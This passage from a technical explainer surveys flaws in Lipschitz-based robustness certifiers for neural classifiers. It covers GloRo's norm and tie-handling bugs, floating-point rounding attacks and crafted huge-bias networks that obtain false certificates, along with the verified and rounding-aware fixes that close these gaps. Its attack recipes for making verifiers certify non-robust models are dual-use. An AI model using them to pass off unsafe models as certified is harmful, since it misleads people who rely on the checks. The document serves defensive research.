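One bug is in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when it rescales a vector, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length. This is harmless if the length is around 1, but if the weights are very small, the added amount can exceed the length, and the program underestimates the norm. For a layer with the single weight 10⁻⁵, it computed a norm of about 0.94 × 10⁻⁵.

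To exploit this bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This rescaling leaves the network's decisions and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but it eventually makes the computed constant far too small. GloRo's program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so at most 13.2% of the test images were robust at 1.58. If someone published such a model, anyone who checked it with this software would wrongly conclude that it was highly robust.

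The other bug concerns ties. GloRo abstains if a rival class's score, raised by the most it could gain, exceeds the top score. The program should have left only the predicted class out of this comparison, but it left out every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the program certified the prediction at any radius, although the true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

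The rounding error appears with weights around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision. The computed Lipschitz constant becomes exactly zero, and the program again certifies everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original receives the same label. The program computes with exact fractions and obtains the norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. They assumed a few standard mathematical facts without proof, such as the inequality between the spectral and Frobenius norms.

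For normally trained networks, the safe bounds certified almost as many images. The verified program certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, which was 0.02 percentage points less than GloRo's program. The difference was 0.05 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The faults therefore had little effect on these results, and the danger lies mainly in weights or inputs that someone has chosen to trigger them.

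The main drawback was the time needed to compute the norms beforehand, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Certifying one output then took about 8 milliseconds. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

### Rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic

Most certifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) tested whether an attacker can exploit this rounding. They began with linear classifiers, for which the certified radius equals the robustness radius in exact arithmetic, leaving no gap between the two that could mask a rounding error. Their attack moves the input towards the boundary by almost exactly the computed radius and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values.

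The attack succeeded in about half of the cases against random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs. This figure overstates the problem, because rounding can also make the perturbation appear shorter than it is. The success rate fell to about 5% when Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on the perturbation's length to be within the certified radius. The same requirement reduced the highest success rate for linear MNIST classifiers from 23% to 0.16%. Any rate above zero disproves the guarantee, but the violations can be as small as the thirteenth decimal place.

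Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the size of the numbers and the length of the calculation. Jin and colleagues constructed a case in which the error reached about 1,000 on a radius of around 3 × 10¹⁶. That error is tiny relative to the radius, but no fixed margin covers all such cases.

They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value and rounds the ends outwards at every operation. The certifier then reports the lower end of the final range. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Tobler and colleagues solve the same problem with exact fractions, which require more computation.

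### Rounding in the network

Even a certifier that makes no errors proves a statement about the network's exact scores, but the network in use computes rounded ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave normally in one computing environment and give wrong labels in another. None of the verifiers they tested detected this behavior.

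Lipschitz certificates are usually much smaller than the true radius, but this margin does not always absorb ordinary rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on their three networks and found false certificates for all three.

The slack from a loose Lipschitz bound shrinks with the radius, but the rounding error does not. To certify a radius ε, the gap must exceed Lε. If L is ten times the true constant, the check has at least 0.9Lε of slack. With L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, that is 9 × 10⁻⁸, about the size of one rounding error for a number near 1. As Goodfellow remarked, functions on a computer change in jumps. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant.

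Murray's search started from test images and moved to points very close to the decision boundary. In 32-bit arithmetic, it found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for these networks on any test image.

That changed when Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and gave the output layer a bias that cancels its effect. In exact arithmetic, the scores barely change, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same because they do not depend on biases. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the information in the units' values, and subtracting the million afterwards does not restore it.

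The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of them at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of all CIFAR-10 certificates). The search can miss adversarial examples, so the true numbers may be higher.

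### Subtracting the rounding error from the gap

Murray's corrected method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and accounts for rounding separately. It certifies a radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed gap − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

E_x is an upper bound on the rounding error in the gap at the input, and E_ball is an upper bound on that error anywhere within ε of the input. The proof starts with the computed gap at the input and subtracts E_x to get a lower bound on the exact gap there. It then subtracts Lε to bound the exact gap at any other point in the ball, and E_ball to bound the computed gap at that point. Suppose the computed gap at the input is 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.4. The ordinary check subtracts only Lε = 0.8, which leaves 0.2. If E_x and E_ball are both 0.05, the remainder is 0.1 and the certificate stands, but if both are 0.15, the remainder is −0.1 and the method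 refuses the certificate.

The program calculates the error bounds layer by layer. A layer can multiply the error it receives by about its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of its inputs. The program must also rule out numbers too large for the format, which would invalidate the error formulas. The altered networks have huge hidden values, which make their error bounds huge, so the method certifies none of their images at the usual radii. It also rejects every false certificate that Murray found at tiny radii.

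These error bounds assume the worst case in every layer. Before releasing a model, one can tighten them by running the model in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values differ. One can also replace the theoretical limits on the hidden values with their measured sizes, which are much smaller. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified with each check for 32-bit networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

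| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case error bounds | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

With the measurements, the drop is at most about 1.5 percentage points everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where it is 13. The CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius. Long inputs produce large rounding errors, and a small radius makes the Lipschitz term small. On CIFAR-10, the average worst-case rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average Lipschitz allowance. Network size does not explain the larger drop, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and drops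 by only half a point. Its inputs are about 35 times as long as the radius.

The method is also much faster than the verified certifier. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. This reduces the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, though part of the speedup comes from a newer laptop. Checking one input takes 2 to 8 milliseconds with the worst-case bounds and 5 to 16 milliseconds with the measurements.

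Rounding can reduce certified robust accuracy more for methods that bound the outputs directly than for the Lipschitz method. On CIFAR-10, when Murray ignored rounding in the network, certified robust accuracy was 41.3% for the verifier GPUPoly and 36.0% for the Lipschitz method. When he allowed for 32-bit rounding, it fell to 3.0% for GPUPoly and to 27.5% for the Lipschitz method with the measurements. GPUPoly had the easier task because it only had to certify an infinity-norm box inside the 2-norm ball.

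The corrected check certifies exactly as many inputs as the ordinary one in 64-bit arithmetic, but none in 16-bit arithmetic. This matters for larger networks, which often use low precision to save computation. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, whose training relies on reduced precision. Murray's proofs also don't yet cover the specialised operations of many accelerator chips.

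### Repairing a certifier and repairing an estimate

Until someone corrects these faults, a certifier's output is only an estimate, since it may exceed the true radius without warning. An adversary can make that estimate very bad, as the MNIST network certified at 1.58 shows. Neither program yet combines all the protections. Tobler and colleagues verified their code, but only for a network in exact arithmetic. Murray's theory covers rounded networks and has a machine-checked proof, but no one has formally verified the Python program that applies it.

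Yet each fault broke an identifiable step in the argument, and calculating that step correctly restores the guarantee. The software can replace the underestimated norm with an upper bound and subtract the rounding error that the check ignored. These corrections shrink the certified radius, as the CIFAR-10 results show. A CLEVER score cannot be repaired in this way, because even fully verified code would establish only the largest gradient norm among the sampled points.
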